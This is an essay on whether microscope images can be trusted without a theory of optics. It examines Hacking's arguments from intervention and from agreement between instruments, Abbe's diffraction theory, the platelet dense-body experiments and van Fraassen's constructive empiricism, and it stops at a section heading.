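# Trusting Microscope Images Through Intervention, Without a Theory of Optics

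## How microscopes make images, and what believing them was thought to require

Philosophers of science ask whether someone who cannot explain how a microscope works may believe what it shows. Most users are in that position. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking remarked in *Microscopes* (1983), a chapter of his book *Representing and Intervening*, that hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. He thought they could trust their images anyway, because they manipulate what they look at and get the same picture from instruments that work on different physical principles. Bas van Fraassen holds that a scientist can use such images without believing in the tiny things they seem to depict. Other philosophers have objected that Hacking's own reasons depend on theory.

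Theory can enter microscopy when people build an instrument, when they operate it, and when they justify believing its results. Building an instrument often requires a lot of theory. Frits Zernike derived the phase-contrast microscope in 1934 from a theory of image formation some sixty years old, and Hans Busch had already seen that the same theory made an electron microscope possible, according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive. But builders also achieved a lot through craft. English makers working by trial and error matched German microscopes designed from theory until about 1910, and engineers went ahead with the electron microscope although physicists expected the beam to burn up whatever it struck.

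Operating a microscope takes much less theory than designing one. An interference-contrast microscope puts lopsided fringes around objects. Wave optics explains the fringes, but a technician can learn to disregard them through practice. The philosophical dispute is about a separate question, what justifies trusting the instrument. A biologist might have good reason to trust a microscope that only a physicist could have designed, or might be entitled to trust it only because some physicist can vouch for it.

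### Lenses, stains and artifacts

In an ordinary light microscope, light passes through a thin specimen and into a nearby lens called the objective. The objective forms an enlarged image, which the eyepiece enlarges again. At each stage the image can acquire artifacts, which are features produced by the instrument or the specimen's preparation rather than by its structure.

Simple lenses produce artifacts in several ways. Lens-makers polish glass by random rubbing, which gives it a spherical surface that focuses rays from the edge of the lens closer to the lens than rays from the middle. This defect, spherical aberration, turns a point on the specimen into a smear. Chromatic aberration arises because glass bends blue light more than red, so the colours focus at different distances and leave fringes around edges. Coma, a related defect, turns a round spot into a comet shape. Bracegirdle (1977),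 in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, describes how early makers placed a small aperture behind the objective to block rays from the edge of the lens. The aperture sharpened the image, but it also dimmed it, reduced the detail the lens could separate and added spurious effects.

Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant who improved microscopes in his spare time, developed the better cure. Opticians already knew that joining a crown-glass lens to a flint-glass one cancels most of the colour error. Lister found that such a pair has two points, one on each side, where the spherical error is minimal. If a second pair is placed so that one of its own points of minimal error falls where the first pair forms its image, the two pairs multiply the magnification without multiplying the errors. Lister published the result in 1830.

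Even with good lenses, living tissue is hard to see because it is mostly transparent. Aniline dyes, developed in the nineteenth century, made microbes and much else visible. Hacking gives them more of the immediate credit for the surge of discoveries after about 1870 than he gives optical theory. But most of these dyes are poisonous. The cell on a stained slide is dead and quite possibly damaged, and the stain may have created some of what the viewer sees.

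### Abbe's account of the image

Until the 1870s, people thought of a microscope as a stronger magnifying glass that worked by refraction, the bending of light as it enters and leaves glass. Ernst Abbe, a physicist working with the instrument maker Carl Zeiss in Jena, started with the same assumption. Around 1869, a microscope built to his calculations performed worse than Zeiss's earlier products. According to WikiLectures' *Abbe's theory*, Abbe then found that he had accounted for refraction but not diffraction, the spreading of light when it meets fine structure.

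Abbe's theory of 1873 is easiest to follow for a specimen of evenly spaced parallel lines, such as a ruled grating or the markings on a diatom, a microscopic alga. Some of the light passes straight through the specimen, and the rest leaves in separate beams at definite angles, which are wider when the lines are closer together. The objective collects the beams that fall within its cone of acceptance and focuses each to its own bright spot behind the lens. According to a Zeiss teaching exercise, a user can see these spots by taking out the eyepiece and looking down at the back of the objective through a small auxiliary telescope. Further up the tube, the beams overlap and interfere to form the image.

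*Pioneers in Optics* describes Abbe's demonstration kit, which lets a user block some of the spots with a stop and let others through. If only the direct light passes, the lines vanish from the image, although the grating is still there and in focus. If the direct light and the second diffracted beams pass but the first are blocked, the image shows twice as many lines as the grating has. An observer who did not know about the stop could not tell from the image that anything was wrong.

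The same reasoning fixes the finest detail a light microscope can show. To image the lines, the objective must catch the direct light and at least one first diffracted beam. The most favourable arrangement sends the direct light in along one edge of the cone and the diffracted beam along the opposite edge. Let α be half the angle of the cone and n the refractive index of the medium between specimen and lens. Light from neighbouring lines a distance d apart must then differ in path by one wavelength λ, so that 2 d n sin α = λ. Abbe gave the quantity n sin α a name, the numerical aperture (NA), and the limit becomes

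d = λ / (2 × NA).

For green light of 550 nanometres and an aperture of 1.4, d is 550 / 2.8, or about 196 nanometres. Lines closer together than that merge, and more magnification only enlarges the blur. In air the aperture cannot exceed 1, so the limit for the same light is 275 nanometres. Filling the gap between the specimen and the lens with oil makes an aperture of 1.4 possible.

Other microscopes rely on different physical processes. A fluorescence microscope filters out the illuminating light and forms its image from light that the specimen, or a dye attached to it, gives off at another wavelength. A phase-contrast microscope delays either the direct or the diffracted light relative to the other, which turns differences in refractive index inside a transparent specimen into differences in brightness. A transmission electron microscope passes a beam of electrons through a very thin specimen,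 and the parts that scatter electrons most strongly appear dark.

### When distrust was reasonable

Around 1800, the French anatomist Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of histology (the study of tissues), did not allow microscopes in his laboratory. He wrote that people who observe in obscurity each see in their own way. Hacking considers the ban sensible on optical grounds, because microscopes at the time mostly showed artifacts.

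Elizabeth Haigh (1984), in *How to Study Life*, a chapter on Bichat's method, agrees that his caution was reasonable but attributes it mainly to his philosophy. Bichat belonged to a school that held that all knowledge comes through the senses, and he thought that looking for the hidden fine structure of organs was a futile search for first causes. He was willing to use a hand glass because it helped the eye without producing new images to interpret. Haigh also notes that he broke his own rule by describing at length a system of "exhalant" vessels that nobody could see. Better lenses alone might not have changed Bichat's mind, so his ban is weaker evidence about the optics of 1800 than Hacking takes it to be.

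The dispute over globules is better evidence. In 1823 the zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that all animal tissues consist of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. That size (about 3,300 nanometres) is far above the limit Abbe later calculated, so the lenses were at fault, not a law of nature. In 1827 Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin looked at similar tissues with Lister's improved microscope and found fibres in muscle and no central nucleus in human red blood cells. Bracegirdle later examined modern slides of muscle and blood with a surviving Lister microscope of 1826. Its remaining objective has an aperture of only 0.16, but it clearly showed the stripes in the muscle and enough detail in the red cells to support the 1827 description. Hodgkin and Lister saw a fainter image because their slides, unlike Bracegirdle's, were not stained.

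Their contemporaries could not settle the matter so easily. An 1829 reviewer of *Elements of General Anatomy* complained that equally honest and acute microscopists kept getting conflicting results, which made all their observations suspect. In 1837, ten years after Hodgkin and Lister's paper, a reviewer of Hodgkin's *Lectures on the Morbid Anatomy of the Serous and Mucous Membranes* noted that other skilled observers claimed to have resolved the fibres themselves into globules, and was unwilling to attribute this to optical illusion. Hodgkin had a good argument against globules as building blocks, which was that some whole living animalcules are smaller than a single globule. The reviewer replied that this counted equally against every theory of ultimate structure, including fibres. According to Hacking, serious debate about whether globules were artifacts continued into the 1860s.

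Historians have become wary of the claim that microscopes were toys until good lenses arrived. Ratcliff, in *The Quest for the Invisible*, rejects the view that the eighteenth century had no serious microscopy, and Boris Jardine, in the Whipple Museum's *The Problems with Lenses, and the 19th-century Solution*, doubts how directly correcting aberrations affected discovery. Still, nobody in the 1820s could tell from a single image whether the round shapes in it were part of the tissue.

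The accepted theory of the microscope was a theory of refraction, and it was wrong about fine detail. Abbe corrected it in 1873, but users were slow to accept the correction. Hacking followed one passage through successive editions of Gage's *The Microscope*, long the standard American textbook. In 1901 Gage reported that many still favoured the older view, on which a microscope works like the unaided eye or a camera. In the 1916 edition he conceded that some striking experiments supported Abbe, but objected that their conditions never arise in ordinary use. The passage was essentially unchanged in the 1941 edition.

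It is hard to accept that justified belief requires a correct theory of image formation. If it did, Hodgkin and Lister would have been no more justified in believing in their fibres than Milne-Edwards was in believing in his globules, and Gage's readers would have been unjustified in believing most of what they saw. Theory was still useful, though. Lister understood aberrations very well and designed his lenses to remove them, and the refraction theory is a good approximation for details much larger than a wavelength of light, such as muscle fibres.

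### Patches of colour and the limits of the observable

Abbe's theory also cast doubt on whether people see through microscopes at all. A president of the Royal Microscopical Society concluded that "there can be no comparison between microscopic and macroscopic vision", since microscopic vision depends on diffraction and macroscopic vision does not. Philosophers had similar doubts for other reasons. Gustav Bergmann brought to America the outlook of the logical positivists, who wanted to tie scientific statements closely to experience. In 1943 he wrote that when he looked through a microscope, "all I see is a patch of color", which crept across the field like a shadow over a wall. He held that only language and pictorial imagination lead us to treat microscopic objects as physical things.

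Grover Maxwell, in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), replied that this reasoning proves too much. It would imply that people who wear glasses describe shadows while everyone else describes objects, and that a person indoors can only infer that it is raining until somebody opens the window. Maxwell described a series that starts with looking through a vacuum, then through a windowpane, glasses, binoculars, a low-power microscope and a high-power microscope. There is no natural point in the series where observation ends. We can draw a line for convenience, but where we draw it depends on our purpose, and Maxwell thought it absurd that moving the line could change whether a thing is real.

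Maxwell made the point with an invented scientist called Jones, who lives before microscopes and supposes that tiny "crobes" spread disease. Jones's disinfectants cut the death rate by 40 per cent in ten years, but philosophers argue that crobes are convenient fictions because nobody could ever observe them. Then someone invents the microscope, and people can see the crobes. Maxwell admitted that he was attacking a cruder position than Bergmann's. Bergmann seems to have taken sensations, not tables and chairs, as the basis of observation, and that view is harder to refute.

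In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen restored a line between the observable and the unobservable. His position, constructive empiricism, holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things and events are true, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. Acceptance also involves a commitment to work within the theory. A person who accepts cell biology in this sense talks about cells, explains things by them and plans experiments around them, just as a believer would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* stresses that this is a doctrine about the aim of science, so it allows people to believe more than science requires.

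The argument then depends on what counts as observable. As a rough guide, van Fraassen calls a thing observable if there are circumstances in which we would perceive it without instruments if it were present to us. The moons of Jupiter are observable because a traveller could go there and look, but no one can shrink to the size of a blood platelet, so platelets are not. On this view, a person using a microscope sees an image and may or may not believe that it depicts cells. The line between observable and unobservable falls between the magnifying glass and the low-power microscope, almost exactly where Bichat drew his, though for a different reason.

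Maxwell's series is a weaker objection to this position than it was to Bergmann's. Van Fraassen grants that "observable" is vague, but a vague word is still useful if it has clear cases on both sides. He also doesn't need to say that platelets are less real than tables. He takes statements about them literally, as true or false, and asks only what a scientist has to believe. Winning an argument over the word "see" would not change his position much either. Hacking himself conceded that a reader could count everything visible in a light microscope as observable and still keep the main positions of constructive empiricism, with the line between observable and unobservable drawn at a somewhat smaller size.

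## Hacking's case: manipulate the specimen and compare unlike instruments

In *Microscopes*, Hacking argues that nobody learns to use a microscope just by looking through it. Beginners may see a reflection of their own eye, or Bergmann's creeping patch of colour. They can't tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland until they have started dissecting a fruit fly under low magnification. Hacking thought philosophers misunderstood microscopes because they imagined someone who only peers through a hole in a black box with a light at the other end, and asked how that person could know what was really inside.

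### Learning to see by acting

Hacking's main example of acting on a specimen is microinjection, in which a biologist pushes a very fine glass needle into a cell and injects fluid through it. The biologist first shapes the needle by hand under the microscope, then watches it jerk through the cell wall. They gently turn a screw that presses on a plunger, which is big enough to see and handle without a microscope, and a fatty fluid oozes from the end of the needle. A clumsy operator bursts the cell and has to start again with another, as Hacking did.

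Microinjection is an intervention, because the biologist deliberately changes part of a system to see what else changes. This lets them check the image in a way that looking alone doesn't. They know without a microscope that they are turning the screw, and they know roughly what should happen at the other end of the needle. If the cell wall were only a fringe produced by the lens, they would have no reason to expect it to give way when the needle reached it, or to burst when they pushed too hard.

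Hacking draws the modest conclusion that injecting fluid into just that part of the cell at least reinforces the belief that the part is there as the image shows it. The method works only on things large enough to aim at. The granules in his other main example are about 150 nanometres across, too small to inject, so he needs a different argument for structures of that size.

Hacking compares learning to use a microscope with learning to see, as George Berkeley described it in the eighteenth century. Berkeley held that the eye alone gives a flat picture, and that people come to see depth by moving around and touching things until they associate visual cues with distances. Hacking leaves open whether this is true of infants, but he thinks it is true of ways of seeing that people acquire later. Scuba divers learn to see underwater by swimming around, and microscopists learn by connecting what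 their hands do with what happens in the image.

Berkeley's theory is about how people acquire a skill, and people can acquire a skill and still be wrong. The microscopists who believed in globules in the 1820s had plenty of practice. Hacking must therefore claim that practice now includes ways of catching mistakes that they lacked, and he does. He says that practice creates the ability to tell artifacts of the preparation or the instrument from real structure, and that this ability produces conviction.

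### A theory replaced and a picture kept

Hacking holds that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. He calls physics "simply irrelevant to the biologist's sense of microscopic reality", and adds that some first-class technicians don't even know biology. His more careful claim is that whatever physics a microscopist does rely on is independent of the cells or crystals under study. Someone who trusts wave optics doesn't thereby assume anything about what cells contain, so using a microscope to find out isn't circular.

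When Abbe corrected the theory of the light microscope, people went on believing most of what they had seen through it. If their confidence had come from the theory, the correction should have shaken it. Hacking's other case is the field emission microscope, which has no lenses. A high voltage creates an electric field at an extremely sharp metal tip, strong enough to pull electrons out of the metal. The electrons fly in straight lines to a screen, where they form a hugely enlarged pattern of the places they came from. The German physicist Erwin Müller built the first one with a pointed tip in Berlin in the 1930s. If an experimenter puts molecules on the tip, bright shapes appear on the screen.

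Hacking heard this story from Heinz Post, a philosopher of science. Post had once used the instrument's pictures of anthracene, a molecule made of joined benzene rings, to illustrate the importance of making molecules visible. People took the pictures to confirm August Kekulé's 1865 proposal that benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms. At the time, the accepted theory was that the pictures were more or less shadows that the molecules cast by absorption. Post learned much later that physicists had replaced this theory and now attributed the pictures to diffraction. According to Hacking, people kept regarding the pictures as correct despite the change.

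At least some physicists did let theory affect whether they believed Müller's images. His former student Allan Melmed recalls in the memoir *Erwin W. Müller* that other scientists were very sceptical when Müller interpreted his images as showing single atoms of barium and single molecules of phthalocyanine, a blue-green dye. X-ray work in 1934 had already shown that the phthalocyanine molecule resembles a four-leaf clover. Yamaguchi (2013), in *The direct observations of phthalocyanines*, writes that the doubts about Müller's 1950 report came from both the experiments and the theoretical results of others.

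Their caution was sensible. In *Field emission microscope for a single fullerene molecule*, Yanagisawa, Bohn and colleagues (2022) put fullerene on the tip, a molecule whose sixty carbon atoms form a nearly round cage. The screen still showed crosses and pairs of leaves. Their experiments and simulations indicated that each pattern comes from a single molecule sitting on a layer of others. Since the molecule is nearly round, the pattern can't be its outline. In *Light-Induced Subnanometric Modulation of a Single-Molecule Electron Source*, Yanagisawa, Bohn and colleagues (2023) traced the shapes to molecular orbitals, the wave-like states that electrons occupy in a molecule. They wrote that the patterns had gone unexplained for over seventy years.

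The latest experiment makes the difference between pattern and shape even clearer. In *Photon-energy-programmable subnanometric electron birth-site control*, Yanagisawa, Sinha and colleagues (2026) shone laser pulses on a single molecule and switched the photon energy between 2.99 and 3.18 electronvolts. The pattern changed from an oval ring to two separate lobes and back again. Rotating the light's polarisation or raising its power had no such effect. Their model, which differs from both theories in Post's story, treats each pattern as a sum over several orbitals, and changing the photon energy changes which orbitals contribute most.

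The belief that the bright shapes came from molecules has therefore held up well. Anyone who believed the shapes showed what the molecules look like would have been wrong, at least for fullerene, and we can't tell from Post's story which of the two beliefs people kept. Hacking's example shows that confidence in an image can outlast the theory of the instrument, but it is weak evidence that the confidence was justified. He anticipates this worry, asking whether it is all "a sort of confidence trick", and answers that microscopists can distinguish artifacts from real things without relying on theory.

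### Dots in a blood platelet

Hacking first explains what it would mean for an image to be true. He borrows from E. M. Slayter, who wrote a textbook of optical methods for biologists and called a microscope image a map of the interactions between the specimen and the radiation that forms the image. Hacking adds that a map is good if, once the user has discarded or learned to ignore the artifacts, it shows parts of the specimen in essentially their real spatial relations. The image doesn't have to look the way the specimen would look to a giant eye.

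Hacking's example of how to check this comes from his first experience in a laboratory, where his mentor was the biologist Richard Skaer. They were looking at what Hacking calls "red blood platelets", but that term is a mistake, because platelets and red blood cells are different components of blood. *Platelet δ-Storage Pool Disease* (Dupuis, Bordet and colleagues, 2020) describes platelets as small cells without a nucleus, 2 to 4 micrometres across, whose main function is to clump together and stop bleeding when a blood vessel is damaged.

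At low power, an electron microscope shows small dark dots in platelets. Biologists call them dense bodies, which means only that they are dense to electrons and show up without staining. The dots moved and varied in density with the stage of the cell's development and with disease, so researchers guessed that they did something important in the blood. But the dots might have been artifacts of the electron microscope.

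As a test, Skaer looked for the same dots with an instrument that works differently. He mounted slices of platelets on a metal grid, barely visible to the naked eye, with a capital letter marking each square. He took electron micrographs of the slices and picked out the platelets with the most striking arrangements of dots. He then treated the same specimens with a fluorescent stain and photographed them with a fluorescence microscope.

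The letters on the grid let Skaer find the same platelet in both pictures. If it was in square P of the electron micrograph, he could look in square P of the fluorescence micrograph. (Hacking has a separate argument about what we learn from seeing the grid itself.) Both pictures showed the same grid, the same general cell structure and the same arrangement of dots. Skaer had expected to prove that dense bodies were artifacts, but within five minutes of examining the finished micrographs, he knew he was wrong.

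The dots matched in arrangement, not in fine detail. Dense bodies are smaller than Abbe's limit for a light microscope, so each appears in the fluorescence image as a glowing blur that shows its position but not its shape. Position is enough for Hacking's purpose, because a platelet usually has only three to eight dense bodies, scattered over a few thousand nanometres. He points out that they don't show up under every technique, but this is only weak evidence against their existence, since a stain that attaches to one substance will miss anything that lacks it.

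### The argument from coincidence

Hacking's reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. An electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope repeatedly show the same arrangement of dots in the same piece of the same platelet.
2. The two instruments rely on physical processes, the transmission of electrons and the re-emission of light, that have almost nothing in common.
3. If the dots were artifacts of these processes, it would be a preposterous coincidence for both to produce the same arrangement time and again.
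4. Therefore the dots are very probably structures in the platelet.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely a chance match would be. Suppose a platelet 3 micrometres across is divided into 50 equal patches, each a little under 0.4 micrometres wide, or about twice the smallest distance a good light microscope can resolve. There are about 2.1 million ways to place five dots in different patches. If each microscope produced false dots at random, the two would agree on a given platelet about once in 2.1 million tries, and on several platelets far more rarely. The calculation assumes, however, that the two microscopes' errors are independent. A flaw in the slice itself could produce the same false dots in both images every time.

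Hacking says that nobody in a laboratory goes through this argument. People put the micrographs side by side, see the dots in the same places, and are convinced. They don't need to know what the dots are, because the comparison establishes only that the cell has some structure there. Identifying that structure is a job for other methods.

The argument resembles a well-known defence of scientific realism, the view that successful theories are true and the things they describe exist. A false theory, realists say, could predict many different phenomena correctly only by a cosmic accident, so we should conclude that a theory with that much success is true. This is a form of inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals do. Hacking denies that he is arguing in this way, for four reasons:

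- The realist's argument uses a theoretical vocabulary to account for what people report in an observational one. Hacking has no theoretical vocabulary here, because "dense body" just means something that looks dark in an electron microscope without staining.
- He isn't explaining anything. It is no explanation of the matching dots, he thinks, to say that some definite kind of thing, whose nature nobody yet knows, is responsible for them.
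- He has no theory that predicts a wide range of phenomena, so there is no theory whose success he could appeal to.
- He is choosing between different alternatives. Realists and their opponents argue about whether something is a real but unobservable entity or only a tool of thought. Skaer and his colleagues knew there were dots on the micrograph, and wanted to know whether the instrument had made them or the specimen contained them.

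Hacking is right that the difference in alternatives may matter most. A biologist has to decide whether dense bodies are artifacts before planning the next experiment, whatever they think of scientific realism. Hacking's claim that he isn't explaining anything is harder to accept. He rejects coincidence because a structure in the platelet would make the match unsurprising, and most people would call that an explanation, even if it has very little content. This lets van Fraassen object, since he doesn't think every striking regularity needs an explanation.

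Hacking also concedes that agreement between instruments is an excellent but not conclusive reason for belief. He compares it to seeing dark patches on the road while driving on a hot day. If the patches stay in the same place when we see them from several positions, we conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage. We might still be mistaken, as microscopists sometimes are.

Nederbragt (2003), in *Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory*, points out that the dots in the platelets could have appeared while somebody was collecting, storing or preparing the blood. Both microscopes would then have accurately shown something that isn't in a living person's platelets. A match between two physically different microscopes makes it unlikely that either one produced the dots, but it doesn't rule out that they appeared before the blood was examined. Hacking's definition of the problem covers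 artifacts of preparation as well as of the instrument, so the argument from coincidence solves only part of it.

### The published experiment

Hacking gives no date or reference for Skaer's experiment. The closest published match is a short paper by Skaer, Flemans and McQuilkan (1981), *Mepacrine Stains the Dense Bodies of Human Platelets and Not Platelet Lysosomes*. They too viewed the same platelets in both an electron and a fluorescence microscope. The paper may report the work Hacking remembered, or Skaer may have done a similar experiment earlier. Either way, Skaer, Flemans and McQuilkan were not investigating whether dense bodies are real.

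Haematologists used mepacrine, a fluorescent antimalarial drug, to count dense bodies with a light microscope. Rendu, Nurden and colleagues (1979), for instance, counted an average of 5.4 per platelet in 40 healthy people. But counts with mepacrine had differed from counts with the electron microscope. One possible reason was that mepacrine was marking lysosomes, the compartments in which cells break down waste. This was plausible, since Dupuis and colleagues report that dense bodies derive from lysosomes. Skaer, Flemans and McQuilkan compared the two kinds of image and found that mepacrine stains dense bodies, not lysosomes.

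In Hacking's version, the fluorescence image tests the electron microscope, whereas in the 1981 paper the electron microscope tests the fluorescent stain. The researchers begin by trusting different instruments. This wouldn't matter much when the images agree, because agreement supports both, but it would matter a great deal if they disagreed. Hacking's Skaer would have taken a mismatch as a sign that dense bodies were artifacts, whereas the 1981 paper would have concluded that mepacrine was marking something else. Deciding which instrument was at fault would have required other knowledge about platelets.

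Researchers had found earlier that dense bodies vanish when platelets are fixed (chemically preserved) in a solution without calcium. Skaer knew this subject well, having published *The localization of calcium and phosphorus in human platelets* with two colleagues (Skaer, Peters and Emmines 1974). The finding has two possible explanations. Platelets may have real stores of calcium, which wash out in a solution that lacks it. Or the calcium in the usual solution may form deposits in the platelet, in which case the dark dots are the kind of artifact that worried Nederbragt. Such a deposit could stay in the slice and appear under both microscopes.

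Unfixed platelets provide a better test. According to Dupuis and colleagues, in 1966 Brian Bull described round and tadpole-shaped dark bodies in whole platelets that he had neither fixed nor stained. No fixing solution could have deposited calcium in them. Researchers showed in the following decade that the platelet's own calcium makes the bodies opaque to electrons.

Laboratories still count dense bodies in whole, air-dried platelets because the bodies are easy to pick out there (Gunning, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020, *A Morphometric Analysis of Platelet Dense Granules of Patients with Unexplained Bleeding*). A slice contains only a sliver of the platelet, and the heavy metals used to fix and stain it make other structures look dark too. Hacking conflates the two methods when he defines dense bodies as things that show up without any preparation and then describes looking for them in slices.

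Gunning and colleagues also checked whether storage affects the count. They took two tubes of blood from each of 35 healthy volunteers, examined one tube from each pair immediately, and sent the other by air to Kansas City and back. The fresh samples averaged 4.4 dense bodies per platelet, and the shipped samples, examined 48 hours after the blood was drawn, averaged 4.3. So storing blood for two days does not create or destroy many dense bodies.

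Inherited disease provides another kind of evidence. People with Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome have almost no dense bodies, although laboratories prepare their blood in the same way as everybody else's. They also bleed easily and have pale skin and eyes, because the genes responsible also affect the pigment-carrying parts of other cells. If the preparation created dense bodies, it would be very odd for just these people to lack them. Dense bodies are less closely linked to bleeding in general. Gunning and colleagues found a shortage of them in 499 of 1,080 patients with unexplained bleeding.

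Biologists now know what the dots are, a question Hacking left open. Dense bodies, which most haematologists now call dense granules, are packages of small molecules. They hold about 90 per cent of the serotonin circulating in the body, a very high concentration of calcium, chains of phosphate, and the nucleotides ADP and ATP. When a platelet becomes active at a wound, its dense bodies fuse with the outer membrane and release their contents. The ADP makes neighbouring platelets change shape and clump together, and the calcium helps the blood to clot. The early guess that the dots were important in blood biology was correct.

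### Hacking's full list of grounds

Hacking meant the argument from coincidence to be only part of his case. He calls it one "compelling visual element" that works together with other experiments and with what people understand about the specimen. At the end of *Microscopes* he lists everything that convinces us that the structures we see are real.

Hacking argues that we trust microscope images partly because we have succeeded in getting rid of aberrations and artifacts, which Bichat's contemporaries had not done in 1800. We have removed many artifacts, we know how to disregard others, and we keep looking for ones we have missed. We can also physically interfere with the structures we see, as in microinjection, and instruments that use entirely different physical principles show much the same structures in the same specimen. We also clearly understand most of the physics used to build the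 instruments, but Hacking says this plays a relatively small part in our conviction.

This view is milder than his remark that physics is irrelevant. The two are compatible if they are about different people. A biologist can be fully convinced by a micrograph without knowing any optics, while scientists as a whole have a little more reason to trust it because some of them know optics. Hacking relies on this knowledge elsewhere in the chapter, where he says that designers know in principle exactly how a new instrument will work because optics is so well understood. His considered view is that optics helps, but that we would still have good grounds for belief if we knew much less of it.

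Hacking finds biochemistry more convincing than the physics of the instruments. Chemical tests confirm that the structures we pick out by eye also differ in their chemical properties. He was already recommending biochemistry for dense bodies, which he thought microscopy alone could never fully explain, and he mentions a device combining an electron microscope with a spectroscope that could analyse a dense body into its elements on the spot. Nederbragt takes up this suggestion and points out that biochemistry would support a small theory about what the dots are, as well as confirming that they exist.

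An image can be accurate and still tell us little without this kind of knowledge. In March 1947, *Life* magazine put an electron micrograph on its cover and called it the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said the title made no sense, given how little people then knew about what a gene was. Hacking agrees, and he thinks people came to believe in the bands on chromosomes partly because they saw them and partly because they worked out what the bands might be for.

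The last item on Hacking's list is the large number of modest generalisations that let biologists control what happens under the microscope. He contrasts these with a grand deductive theory of the cell, which he says doesn't exist. Platelet research has plenty of such generalisations. Dense bodies disappear if the fixing solution has no calcium, glow if the platelets have taken up mepacrine, and release their contents when the platelet becomes active. Hacking's microscopist needs a good deal of practical chemistry and biology of this kind, but can learn it without a theory of how lenses form images.

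## The constructive empiricist case: use the images, withhold belief in what they show

Van Fraassen can accept nearly everything Hacking reports about laboratories, including that biologists inject cells, compare micrographs and learn which fringes to ignore. He denies only that this obliges them to believe in the cells. *Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen 2001) describes microscopes in a way meant to make withholding belief seem natural, and his 2008 book *Scientific Representation* repeats most of that description.

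### Engines instead of windows

Van Fraassen starts with light, which most people would call visible. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box that a lamp shines into without lighting the walls or anything inside. Someone looking through the viewing port sees only blackness until they push a lever that moves an object into the beam, and then they see the object brightly lit. Van Fraassen concludes that people see lit objects and never light itself. They can accept all the facts about which objects are lit, and when, without believing that light is a thing. Aristotle went further and denied that it is one. He rejected the atomists' view that light is a stream of tiny particles and took it to be a state of the transparent medium between the eye and the object.

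Seventeenth-century enthusiasts thought of the microscope as a window onto the smallest parts of nature, and Henry Power even expected it to show the atoms of light. Van Fraassen compares it instead to an electromagnet beneath a sheet of paper sprinkled with iron filings. Switching on the current makes the filings form a pattern of lines. The apparatus has produced something new that everybody can see, and a theory of magnetism has to account for it. People may add that the filings reveal an invisible field, but they can describe, predict and use the pattern without doing so.

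On this view, a microscope produces new phenomena, namely images. The images are observable even in van Fraassen's strict sense, because people look at them directly. Microscopes can therefore test theories whether or not they let anyone see small things. If a theory of the cell predicts the wrong images, it is wrong about something observable, and van Fraassen would reject it as readily as Hacking would.

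### Rainbows and reflected trees

Van Fraassen uses rainbows to explain what sort of thing an image is. Two people standing apart see a rainbow in front of different parts of the cloud, so there is no coloured arch at any one place in the sky. But neither of them is imagining it, since a camera records the rainbow too, and from every position it appears at the same angle, about 42 degrees, around the point opposite the sun. Van Fraassen calls such things "public hallucinations", which lie between images that are physical objects and images that exist only in one person's experience.

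| Image | What it is | Does it depict something real? |
|---|---|---|
| Painting or photograph | A physical object | It may or may not |
| Reflection of a tree in water | A public hallucination | Yes, the tree |
| Rainbow | A public hallucination | No |
| Image in a microscope | A public hallucination | Van Fraassen leaves this open |
| After-image | A private experience | No |

The word "hallucination" suggests that nothing is there, but van Fraassen doesn't mean that, since he applies it to the reflection of a real tree. He also concedes that microscope images differ from rainbows in one important way. Nobody can treat a rainbow as the picture of a solid arch, whereas people can consistently treat a microscope image as the picture of a small thing with the same structure. He asks whether they have to. (A micrograph on film is a photograph and so a physical object, but the same question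 arises about what it depicts.)

His answer depends on the reflected tree. Someone by a lake can see both the tree and its reflection. They can walk along the bank, measure how the tree, the reflection and their own position are related, and find that the relation stays the same. These measurements entitle them to call the reflection a picture of the tree. Someone at a microscope can study the image and their own position, but has no separate view of the paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. If they call the image a picture of a paramecium, they are postulating the kind of relation that the person by the lake measured.

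Paramecia are a poor example for van Fraassen's contrast. Gava (2014), in *Do Constructive Empiricists See Paramecia Too?*, gives their average size as about 0.25 millimetres and takes them, as van Fraassen does, to be invisible without a microscope. But a person with normal sight can distinguish details about 0.07 millimetres apart at reading distance, so a paramecium of that size is visible as a moving speck. The hairs on its surface, or the dense bodies in a platelet, are better examples.

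### Permission to doubt

Van Fraassen argues that reason permits agnosticism about such things but does not require it. His example is the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who believed that light consists of particles. Poisson tried to refute Augustin Fresnel's wave theory with an experiment, but the result supported Fresnel. We can imagine Poisson saying afterwards that he had been wrong, but that no rational person could have believed anything else at the time. Van Fraassen disagrees, because Poisson could have suspended judgement. The evidence might have favoured particles if Poisson had been forced to choose between the two theories, but he did not have to choose.

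Van Fraassen argues that to say otherwise is to say that reason sometimes forbids us to doubt things that are false. He finds this unacceptable and holds that how far we go beyond our evidence is partly up to us. But many people can accept this consequence, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. A jury may be right to convict on the evidence it heard even if new evidence later clears the defendant.

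Van Fraassen's other example is closer to microscopy. Early in the twentieth century, experiments produced what looked like indirect images of subatomic particles, and the particles seemed to behave as lasting, separate things. Later physics made this doubtful, because the number of particles in a region can be indefinite and can differ between observers who are moving differently. Van Fraassen suggests that the particles may be more like rainbows. People could consistently read the early images as pictures of things, but it would have been a mistake to insist on that reading.

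Alspector-Kelly notes in *Should the Empiricist be a Constructive Empiricist?* that van Fraassen argues that empiricists are obliged to limit belief in this way, though not that everyone should be a constructive empiricist. Van Fraassen would therefore consider a biologist who believes in dense bodies rational, but perhaps not a good empiricist.

Van Fraassen says he respects the rationality of people who believe in what microscope images show, so he and Hacking differ only over whether someone can reasonably withhold that belief given the evidence. Hacking thinks manipulation and comparison give microscopists grounds for belief that were unavailable to Bichat's contemporaries, and that anyone who still doubts the dots in a platelet are real is ignoring those grounds. Van Fraassen thinks the believer has taken a risk that other reasonable people may decline.

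### What an agnostic can say about the needle

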